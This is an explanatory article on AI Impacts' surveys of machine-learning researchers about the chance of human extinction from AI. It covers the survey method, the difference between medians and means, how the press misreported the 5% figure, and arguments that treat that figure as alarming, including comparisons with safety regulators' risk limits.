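# How the press, critics and the public have read AI researchers' five-percent extinction estimates

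## The surveys behind the five-percent figure

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to people who had recently published in leading machine-learning venues. Most of the questions are about timing, such as when a machine will be able to fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. A few are about how badly things might go, up to human extinction, and the median answer to those has nearly always been 5%.

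The 5% figure has been reported much more widely than the rest of the survey. Some journalists and commentators present it as a warning from the people who build the technology. Others cite it as a sign that most experts expect no catastrophe, and some critics think nobody should report it as a finding. They are all arguing about the answers to four questions, which differ from one another more than the headlines suggest.

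### Who answered

AI Impacts, based in Berkeley, California, describes its purpose as "answering decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence" (AI Impacts, 2024). Its researcher Katja Grace has led every round of the survey. The grant-makers Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024. The final paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, kept the title, added a fuller account of the 2022 round and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Earlier reports of the 2023 figures relied on a text that had not yet been through a journal's peer review, though the same journal had published the near-identical 2016 survey.

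Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so AI Impacts builds its invitation lists from conference papers rather than by judging who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors from two of the most prestigious conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). The 2016 round was small, with between 213 and 232 answers to each question in one group, on how sharply progress might speed up. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published at either conference the year before, because it was sharing its list of addresses with another survey. That round ran from June to August, and 738 people replied, 17% of those contacted.

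For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts expanded to six venues by adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the group found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and offered each participant $50. It received 2,778 responses, or 15%, in October 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT had put AI in the news daily. Grace and colleagues know of no earlier survey of AI researchers as large. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

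The change of venues does not seem to have spoiled comparisons between the two rounds. Authors from the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 participants, and their opinions were very close to those of the full group. People disagree about whether the 15% who replied think like the 85% who did not, and about the wording of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he found them slanted towards existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

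### What they were answering

Two kinds of question in the survey mention extinction. In 2023 each respondent received one question of each kind.

The first is the extremely-bad-outcome question. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents were to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through good, neutral and bad to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The much-quoted 5%, in its oldest form, is the median probability that respondents gave to the "extremely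 bad" outcome.

The other kind is the extinction question, which AI Impacts added after 2016. Respondents wrote down the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". What that something was depended on which of three versions they received:

- In the general version it was "future AI advances", with no further condition.
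- In the loss-of-control version it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- In the 100-year version, new in 2023, it was "future AI advances" again, but with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Only the 100-year version of the question has a time limit. Respondents answering any of the others, including the one about extremely bad outcomes, could have been thinking of 2040 or 3000.

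AI Impacts assigned people to versions at random to test whether small changes in wording affect the answers. Random assignment makes the test fair because the groups should otherwise be alike. In 2023 about half got the general version and a quarter got each of the other two. The 100-year version has only 655 answers from 2,778 respondents because about three quarters of them were given another version, but some readers have taken the gap to mean that those researchers refused to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to complaints about the method, 95% of 2023 respondents answered some version of the extinction question and 97% answered the extremely-bad-outcome question.

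Respondents could write any number they liked. Surveys that reuse the question don't always allow this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event in which the audience chose from bands such as 40–60%.

None of the four wordings covers extinction alone. The extremely-bad-outcome question gives extinction only as an example, and the extinction question also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over their affairs. Grace counts this among the survey's limitations. Some respondents wrote comments about catastrophes other than extinction, and she thinks only a small fraction of the 5% may represent everyone dying. The shorthand "AI researchers' extinction estimate" therefore overstates how specific the answers were.

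### The numbers

Nearly all reporting of these results uses the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and a few very high answers can raise it well above the median. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 17.2%. If the highest answer rises to 90%, the mean rises to 23.2% and the median stays at 5%. The real answers are skewed in much the same way.

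| Question | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Answers 2022 | Answers 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 559 | 2,704 |
| Extinction, general version | not asked | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 149 | 1,321 |
| Extinction, loss-of-control version | not asked | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 162 | 661 |
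| Extinction, 100-year version | not asked | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% | not asked | 655 |

Five percent was the median for three of the four questions in 2023 and for one of the two versions of the extinction question in 2022. The median for the remaining question was 10% in both years. About 150 people answered each version in 2022, and with a group that small and answers that varied, the mean could easily be off by a couple of percentage points by chance. In 2023, four to nine times as many people answered the same two questions, with nearly the same results, which is decent evidence that the small samples were not misleading.

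The loss-of-control version has a median of 10%, twice that of the general version. Yet losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances might cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. No respondent gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version. The medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups. In 2023, 47% of those with the general version gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those with the loss-of-control version. That small difference doubled the median because it crossed the halfway mark. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, are a better guide to the size of the difference. The wording probably had some effect, perhaps because a named cause makes a disaster easier to picture, but it is modest.

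The same quirk affects how to interpret the table's most striking feature, the unchanged median for extremely bad outcomes since 2016. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. If slightly more than two more people in every hundred had done so, the median would have been 10% or higher. By 2023, a little over a year later, the share had dropped to 38%, which is a considerable shift in opinion or at least a considerable difference between the two samples. Yet the median was 5% both times, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. A constant median is therefore weaker evidence of constant opinion than one might assume.

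Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers collectively gave HLMI an even chance of existing moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe stayed roughly the same or fell.

### How far apart the answers are

A single figure conceals a great deal of disagreement here. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The low end belongs to the extremely-bad-outcome question; among the versions of the extinction question the 100-year one came lowest, at 41%. (In one passage Grace and colleagues write "greater than" 10% instead of "at least". The second must be right: if 51% of people had gone above 10% on the loss-of-control version, its median could not have been 10%.)

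Grace and colleagues also give the interquartile range, the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. For the general version of the extinction question in 2023, it was 19 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, at least a quarter of those researchers must have put the probability at 19% or more, while half put it at 5% or less. For the loss-of-control version, the range was 29 points, so at least a quarter of that group gave 29% or more. On the extremely-bad-outcome question, one participant in ten gave 25% or more. These high answers pull the means far above the medians.

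The extremely-bad-outcome question has a lower mean than the general version of the extinction question, 9% against 16.2%, but the same median. The format is a likely reason for the lower mean. The extinction question has a single blank, whereas this one asks respondents to spread 100 points over five outcomes, two of them good, so a very high number for one leaves little for the others. The 2023 means were 23% for extremely good, 29% for good, 21% for neutral, 18% for bad and 9% for extremely bad. Many respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

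Medians, unlike means, need not add up to 100%. The five medians for 2023 were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. The 5% covers only the worst category, with ordinary bad outcomes counted separately, and the remaining medians do not describe one person's view. Subtracting the 5% from 100% therefore does not show that the typical researcher is 95% sure things will turn out well.

Seniority made little difference. Among all participants, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those whose work had more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. The gap was clearest for people with twenty years or more in their current area. Of these, 48% gave at least a 5% chance, which puts the group's median a little below 5%.

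### A lower number from 2019, and a missing round

A comparable survey in 2019 found a lower median. Zhang and colleagues, who published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), wrote to 2,652 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that respondents rated the same five outcomes of HLMI, and that the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 2%. The gap has no obvious explanation, since AI Impacts drew on the same conferences in 2016 and 2022 and had a similar response rate, about 20%. A median moves easily when opinion is this spread out, so the groups surveyed may differ less than 2% and 5% suggest, but the lower figure is a reason not to treat 5% as fixed. The 2019 respondents were also fairly hopeful, with a median of 20% for extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts found the same 20% in 2016, and 10% in both 2022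 and 2023.

AI Impacts carried out the 2024 round but, as of early December 2026, has not published the results, so it is not yet clear whether any of this has changed. Its site still lists them as "coming soon". Grace wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in reply to a forum user's request for newer data (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold bet on the outcome, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed settling it because the results had still not appeared.

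Researchers who need a human benchmark therefore still use the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, compares the answers 241 language models gave to the general version of the extinction question with those of the same 1,321 researchers. The researchers answered in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

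## How the press chose and worded the figure

The median answer on extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, but the press treated the two results differently. Journalists who covered the 2016 survey wrote mainly about when machines would outperform people, and several left extinction out. In the spring of 2023, writers were quoting a 10% figure from the 2022 survey. The 5% figure did not make headlines until January 2024, and many of those articles misdescribed it. They tended to understate researchers' concern when they got the number wrong, and to exaggerate the outcome when they described it.

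### 2017: dates and jobs

Grace and her co-authors published the 2016 round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The abstract mostly lists dates. Researchers expected AI to beat people at translation by 2024, at driving trucks by 2027 and at surgery by 2053, and they gave it an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years. The abstract does not mention extinction, so a journalist had to read on to find the 5%.

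Few news reports seem to have emphasized the extinction figure. Weller and Gould (2017), in *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, an article for Business Insider, covered trucks, surgery, school essays and novels but gave no extinction figure. Government Technology's *How soon will artificial intelligence beat humans at our own game?* opened with the fear that machines will take people's jobs and then take over the world, and called it perhaps "not completely unfounded", but offered only dates as evidence. InsideHook called the researchers' analysis "dire", referring to job losses. Sandle, in *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything*, mentioned extinction in the last paragraph, as "only a 5 per cent chance". In his account of New Scientist's report, the most dramatic prediction was that machines would take over all human jobs within 120 years.

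Four articles are a small part of the paper's coverage, which also included reports by the BBC, Newsweek and The Economist. Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, ranked the paper sixteenth among the most discussed articles of 2017, so plenty of journalists could have reported the 5% figure.

Grace herself had drawn attention to the figure in AI Impacts' *Some survey results*, writing that a group of scientists giving their own project a 5% chance of an outcome near extinction was "worthy of special note", though she hedged the remark. Seven years later, Piper's *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024), written for Vox's Future Perfect newsletter, described the 2016 survey as "immediately controversial" and its extinction answers as "eye-popping". That was probably true among people who already followed the subject, but the four articles show little sign of it.

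Reporters were about as careless with the survey's dates as they later were with the 5%. Weller and Gould wrote that AI could automate all human tasks by 2051, but the researchers had given only an even chance of this within 45 years of 2016, which is 2061. InsideHook applied the 45 years to jobs, for which the researchers' answer was 120 years. Those two answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and the gap is another case of wording changing the result. Sandle described the respondents as researchers at Oxford and Yale, but those were the universities that ran the survey.

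Reporting a single date also hid how much the respondents' estimates differed. According to AI Impacts, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years on average, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Sandle did report that Asian researchers expected it sooner.

### 2023: the ten-percent version

The best-known quotations of the 2022 round's results date from the spring of 2023, more than half a year after the round closed. The round produced three median estimates of the probability of catastrophe, two of 5% and one of 10%, and the writers who made the figure famous quoted the 10%.

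In a New York Times column, which Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI* reprints, Ezra Klein quoted the loss-of-control version of the extinction question in full and gave its median correctly. He could equally well have quoted the general version, which had nearly as many answers and a median half as high. Harari, Harris and Raskin's *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), published in the same newspaper, opens by comparing AI to an aeroplane that half its engineers give a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is based on the slogan that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* repeated the claim in April 2023.

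Coverage sometimes left out the percentage. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, gives a share of researchers but no probability. If "could" means any chance above zero, half is too low, since Piper reported that only a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance. If it means something stronger, readers can't tell from the headline how much stronger.

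### January 2024: five percent in the headline

AI Impacts announced the results of the 2023 round on January 4, 2024, in a numbered series of posts on X. DailyAI reproduced the third post, which begins "Median 5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar". The new paper's abstract, unlike the one from 2017, mentioned extinction twice, but it omitted the median. It reported instead that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and that 48% of "net optimists", who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

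The thirteen-year jump in the date for HLMI was arguably bigger news than the 5% figure, which had not changed. Some outlets led with the dates. Catacora (2024), in *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, gave 2116 as the year for full automation, twenty years earlier than the year Business Insider had printed in 2017. But several others put extinction in the headline, and Scientific American soon described the headlines of early January as variations on the 5% theme.

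The abstract and the timing are probably both part of the explanation. By 2023, the year that had just ended, the question of whether powerful AI would kill everyone "had gone mainstream", as Piper put it. The articles were also not independent. New Scientist reported the survey early, under a headline that gave the 5% chance as the scientists' view, and at least three of the outlets discussed below drew on its report. The agreement on the number therefore came partly from outlets repeating New Scientist's reading of the paper.

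The switch from 10% to 5% could make researchers seem less worried to someone who saw only the headlines. In March 2023, the headlines said that half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, and ten months later they said that 58% saw a 5% chance. The two figures came from different questions. The median answer to the first question was 10% in both rounds. Answers to the second had fallen somewhat, but nobody could have learned that by comparing the headlines.

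### Nine invented answers

A small example makes it easier to see which January wordings were right. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of an extremely bad outcome: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 70 percent. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.2%. Five of the nine gave 5% or more, and four gave 10% or more. The real answers followed roughly this pattern, with a cluster near zero and a long tail of high ones.

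The sentences below are simplified versions of claims about the survey, nearly all of them from the press.

| Sentence | Is it true of the nine? | Pushes a reader towards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers say there is a 5% chance | Only as a description of the middle answer; one person gave 5% | Alarm or calm, depending on the reader |
| Most researchers see a 5% chance | No, one in nine does | Calm |
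| Most researchers see at least a 5% chance | Yes, five in nine | Alarm |
| Most researchers see at most a 5% chance | Yes, five in nine | Calm |
| Nearly half see at least a 10% chance | Yes, four in nine | Alarm |
| The average chance given is 5% | Not if "average" means the mean, which is 14.2% | Calm |
| About half see a chance above zero | No, seven in nine do | Calm |
| Only about 5% of researchers see a high chance | No; one in nine gave more than 50%, and four in nine gave 10% or more | Calm |
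| Most researchers do not think it very likely | Yes, eight in nine gave less than 50% | Calm |

A writer could report this group accurately and leave readers either worried or relaxed, depending on which sentence they chose. The third and fourth rows are the clearest case, because the person who answered exactly 5% counts towards both majorities.

The false sentences all make the estimates sound less alarming because of how the answers are distributed. No answer can be below zero, so the four lowest are all within five points of the median, while the highest is 65 points above it. A sentence that puts everyone at 5% raises the low answers slightly and lowers the high ones by much more. A reporter can create this effect without wanting to reassure anyone.

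### A middle answer as the field's verdict

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is the plainest example of the first row. It presents the median answer as a joint statement by researchers, as if it were a measurement. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* does something similar, since "sets the chances" implies that the survey settled the question.

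These headlines attributed to all respondents a view that only about one in five held. On the 2023 question about an extremely bad outcome, 58% gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so about 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%. The other 42% gave less than 5%. The answers were more divided in 2022, when a quarter of respondents gave 0% and 48% gave at least 10%. The remaining 27% of answers, including the median, fell in between.

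Both articles included enough information below the headline to correct it. Gizmodo reported that the overwhelming feeling among respondents was uncertainty, and quoted the paper's warning that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. BroBible reproduced nearly the whole abstract, including the correct shares of respondents.

### The missing "at least"

The most common mistake in these articles is omitting the words "at least". Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was "a 5% chance". Business Insider wrote that almost 58% put the threat at "around 5%". Fox 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) includes the words in its headline but not in its first paragraph about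 the survey. New Scientist, which both Fox 9 and Business Insider drew on, had also omitted them.

About two-thirds of the people whom Business Insider placed "around 5%" had answered 10% or higher. BroBible made the same error with a head count, attributing the 5% to "over 1,500" researchers. That is about 58% of the 2,704 people who answered, and around a thousand of those 1,500 had given 10% or higher.

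Some outlets worded the figure accurately without using more space. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* also quoted New Scientist, and kept "or greater" in both the headline and the text. In September 2024, Time accurately wrote that a majority of AI researchers saw "an at least 5% chance" of extinction or something similarly severe.

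AI Impacts also uses "at least" in a second sense, which may have added to the confusion. In its FAQ on the survey's method, it says that the median view is at least a 5% chance of extinction or similar. Here "at least" describes the median itself. This is a fair summary of the four questions, since one had a median of 10% and a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time, but it differs from the claim about 58% of people.

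In its second sentence, Semafor left out the 5% probability and wrote that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". The other 42% had only given a probability below 5%, and many of them may have given 1% or 2%, but a reader would assume that they disagreed. Semafor's wording makes a mild majority view sound like a firm belief and understates how many researchers think catastrophe is possible.

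The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* gave a different share, reporting that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In the abstract, the 48% refers only to the net optimists, who were 68% of respondents, so it represents about 33% of the whole survey. Since 58% of all respondents gave at least 5%, about four in five of those who weren't net optimists must also have done so. The Independent therefore mistakenly reported a majority as a minority, and based its headline on a view that, by its own account, most participants did not share.

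Gizmodo misreported the same sentence in the abstract. It wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" possibility, when that half had given it 5% or more. This wording implies that the other half saw no risk, which the survey doesn't show. An optimist who answered 3%, for example, would be in the other half.

### Averages, and a percentage of the wrong thing

In the IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) gave the wording of the extinction question almost exactly but reported its 5% median as the mean. He gave the same mean for the version with a 100-year limit. The actual means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. IT Brew wrote of "an average estimate of 5%". This isn't strictly wrong, since "average" can cover a median in everyday English, but most people who learned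 to calculate an average at school will think of the mean.

Whether the mean or the median is the better summary depends on how it is used. The mean suits someone who picks a researcher at random and adopts that person's estimate, because it is the probability they will end up with on average. But an article that calls the 5% median a mean misleads readers about how many respondents gave high answers. If the mean were 5%, a quarter of respondents could have answered 19% or more only if nearly everyone else had answered close to zero.

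Felton also repeated the paper's mistake of writing "greater than" 10% instead of "at least" 10%, and AI Impacts wrote "over 10%" in its January 4 post. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters here because many people answer in round numbers, and a great many of these answers were exactly 10%.

The technology site Decrypt strayed furthest from the data when it wrote that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of catastrophe. This turned a probability into a share of people, an error that Decrypt's reasons for being unworried don't correct. If 5% of a group expected disaster and all the rest saw no risk, the group's median would be zero. The share of researchers who see a "high" chance depends on where high begins, and it can't be worked out from the median.

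Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, had warned against this misreading ten months earlier, explaining that a 5% median does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. She published the warning alongside a chart of every respondent's answers, lined up in order, which makes the point easy to see.

### What the five percent was a chance of

Besides the errors in the number, press coverage described the outcome more narrowly than the survey did. The survey's questions all covered extinction or something comparably bad, but Gizmodo and Semafor both wrote of AI wiping out humanity, and most of the other headlines mentioned only extinction.

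Articles often kept the qualification in the body text. The Independent and Business Insider both added "other extremely bad outcomes", and Time had "similarly severe outcomes". Fox 9 wrote of extinction "and other AI related outcomes", without specifying that those outcomes were bad.

Gizmodo made both kinds of error in its opening sentence, which said scientists give a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording is close to the loss-of-control version of the extinction question, for which the median answer was 10%. Gizmodo therefore described a narrower and grimmer outcome than the one most respondents considered, and gave a number half the relevant group's median. A reader can't tell whether the sentence as a whole is too alarming or not alarming enough.

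Some coverage also dropped the survey's conditions and time limits. The Washington Examiner roughly kept the assumption that HLMI will exist by tying the risk to AI becoming smarter than humans. Gizmodo moved directly from extinction to predictions for the years before 2030 and joked that the machines would at least entertain people before killing them. The survey's 5% estimate is not tied to this decade.

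### Whether five percent is a lot

Some writers told readers how to feel about the number, but their views differed. The Independent called it a small chance. Business Insider reported that most researchers did not think the dramatic outcomes very likely, and its article's web address includes the words "only a 5% chance". BroBible said one might have expected a higher figure, then introduced the rest of the abstract as "even more scary".

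IT Brew began with a "Phew", then asked Grace whether 5% was good or bad. "I think it's totally bad news," she said. Without taking a side, the article then turned to Jon Marler of the security company VikingCloud, who thinks people spend too much time on whether AI will take over and too little on what happens to the business data they put into it.

Grace's other comment from that week appeared in several places. She told New Scientist that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity, and that this was more telling than the exact percentage. Business Insider printed the first part of this a few lines after saying that researchers don't think such outcomes very likely. Both statements are true, because someone who gives a 5% chance considers the outcome neither likely nor strongly implausible. A writer can therefore use the same figure to alarm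 or reassure readers.

These articles show which mistakes journalists made and how those mistakes arose. They can't show which tone was more common, because nobody chose them as a representative sample of the coverage. The Washington Examiner and Business Insider worked from the same New Scientist report, but one sounded like a warning and the other like a reassurance.

Piper's piece for Vox was longer than the news items and included most of the detail they had no room for. She reported the 2022 median but added that it "obscures some fierce disagreement", citing the 48% of respondents who answered 10% or more and the 25% who answered zero. She gave the results of the extinction question as a range of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. She also raised the obvious doubts about the survey, including the possibility that the most optimistic researchers hadn't bothered to reply. She concluded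 that machine-learning researchers, like everyone else, are "radically unsure" whether powerful AI will be wonderful or catastrophic.

That summarizes the data better than any of the headlines, though she relied rather heavily on one argument. She wrote that three rounds with similar results make it hard to believe that the first was a fluke. Similar results do make a sampling accident unlikely, but they don't rule out a bias that recurs in every round, such as worried people being more willing to answer. Her point that respondents in 2023 had surely thought about the question before is stronger, and it answers a complaint that was reasonable in 2016.

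Even Piper made one mistake when describing the paper's chart of all the answers. She wrote that most respondents consider both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes "probable", but she should have written "possible". The probabilities of the five outcomes add up to 100%, so two of them can't both be more likely than not.

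## Why some read five percent as alarming

People who find a median of 5% alarming combine it with a further premise. Katja Grace's premise is that the public had assumed the experts saw no danger. Others multiply the 5% by the number of people alive, or compare it with the risks that safety regulators allow. The best-known argument compares AI to an aeroplane that its own engineers distrust, and it relies mostly on a different number from the same survey.

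### Insiders who do not rule it out

Grace's argument depends least on the figure. She said in January 2024 that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity. In the FAQ on AI Impacts' blog, she explains that the survey shows some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk, though people have often assumed that none do. If none did, she argues, everyone else would have a strong reason to relax. She concludes that the concern deserves serious investigation, but she calls the exact numbers rough estimates and doesn't ask anyone to act on them.

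The data support her. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so "most" is accurate for any cut-off for "strongly implausible" up to 5%. The argument would work nearly as well if those respondents had answered 2%.

The argument also holds up against a common complaint about expert surveys. OODA Loop quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who says such surveys "don't have a good track record" and points to a 2012 study in which AI experts' long-run predictions were no more accurate than the public's. That is a reason not to rely on the 5% figure, but it weakens Grace's argument much less, because researchers who can't forecast AI can't vouch for its safety either. Evidence that unworried researchers had mostly declined the survey would weaken her argument more.

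Because the argument assumes so little, it supports only a limited conclusion. It is a reason to avoid complacency and do research, but it doesn't establish how much research to do or whether to slow AI down. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came to a similar conclusion in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the reposted report of a survey they ran before AI Impacts began its own. The experts they surveyed gave a 31% chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, and Müller and Bostrom considered this reason enough to study its possible impact. They also made the case without a percentage, saying they knew of no compelling reason to expect superintelligent systems to be good for humanity.

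A UK government paper from 2023 also made this argument. DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* quotes its statement that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable future systems. That statement is weak on its own, since the same could be said of many things nobody worries about. The survey strengthens it, because researchers could have written zero and most of them wrote a higher number.

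### Probability times stakes

Five percent of the world's population of about 8 billion is 400 million, which statisticians would call the expected number of deaths. If the future could run many times over, with everyone dying in one run out of twenty and nobody dying in the others, the average would be 400 million deaths per run, roughly five times the death toll of the Second World War.

The sum is correct, but the 5% is a doubtful input, because Grace suspects that only a small fraction of it represents everyone dying. If that fraction were a fifth, the expected deaths would fall to 80 million. The same survey could also support a much higher figure, because an expected value normally uses the mean. The general version of the extinction question had a mean of 16.2% in 2023, which would give about 1.3 billion deaths.

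A soft estimate doesn't become firmer when you multiply it. Suppose a researcher wrote 5% but would have been about as comfortable with 1% or 15%. Then the expected deaths could equally be 80 million or 1.2 billion. "400 million deaths" sounds more solid than "5%" because it resembles a casualty count, but there is no more evidence behind it. (Whether there is any evidence behind the 5% is a separate dispute.)

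The calculation also depends little on the survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists several illustrative scenarios, including one named after Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, in which the probability of doom is around 0.01% or lower. But 0.01% of 8 billion is still 800,000 deaths, enough to justify action on almost any other hazard. If both this figure and the survey's 5% median lead to alarm, the alarm comes mainly from the size of the population. Many people would accept that because they think small probabilities matter when everyone is at risk, but they can't then present the 5% median as their main evidence.

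*The Economics of p(doom)* also reverses the calculation, asking what maximum probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth, and how much that planner would pay to reduce the probability to zero. These are better questions than how many deaths to expect, because they weigh the benefits of AI against the risk. They are also harder to answer, and the paper describes putting numbers on p(doom), a person's own probability of AI catastrophe, as "a daunting task".

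Some readers of the survey find the probability alarming in itself. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, that researchers put the risk high enough to justify "big investments and sacrifices". He also thinks 5% understates their concern. Because the median jumps between round numbers, he puts the "real" median at about 8%. That is reasonable for the extinction question but too high for the question about extremely bad outcomes, where far fewer people gave 10% or more.

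"High enough" is Mowshowitz's own judgement. The respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Two people can both estimate the risk at 5% and want opposite policies. Showing that 5% is too much requires a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

### Risks that regulators tolerate

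Safety regulators usually state their standards for acceptable risk per year. One version of the extinction question covers the next 100 years, so its median answer of 5% can be converted to an annual risk. If the risk *p* is the same every year, the chance of getting through all 100 years is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 95% gives a *p* of about 0.000513, or 1 in 1,950 a year.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. HSE would normally rule out an activity whose risk is unacceptable, whatever its benefits. An activity whose risk is tolerable may continue if those responsible keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

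| HSE guideline | Yearly risk | How 1 in 1,950 compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper limit for a worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | About half the limit |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | About 5 times the limit |
| Upper limit for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | About 2.6 times the limit |
| Level below which a risk of death is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 500 times the level |

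The public limit is the natural one to use, because HSE wrote it for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The median researcher estimates a risk about five times that limit.

Assuming the same risk every year probably makes the comparison less alarming than it should be. Few people think AI will be equally dangerous in 2030 and 2100. If the whole 5% fell within one twenty-year period, the yearly risk in that period would be about 1 in 390.

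The comparison depends more on how the outcome is defined. HSE's limit for the public's risk of death, 1 in 10,000 a year, adds up to about 1% over a century. The survey's 5% exceeds that only if more than about a fifth of it represents people dying. Grace suspects that only a small fraction does, which could put the estimate below the limit. Permanent disempowerment would be unacceptable too, but HSE's limit doesn't cover it.

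A limit on each person's risk takes no account of everyone dying together. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains that risk analysts separate individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, which concerns events with many fatalities. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is a societal one. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major hazard sites, the tolerable frequency of an accident is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Extending that rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of one in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant the rule to be used this way, and says that the 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. The result mainly shows that ordinary safety rules stop applying at scales far smaller than extinction.

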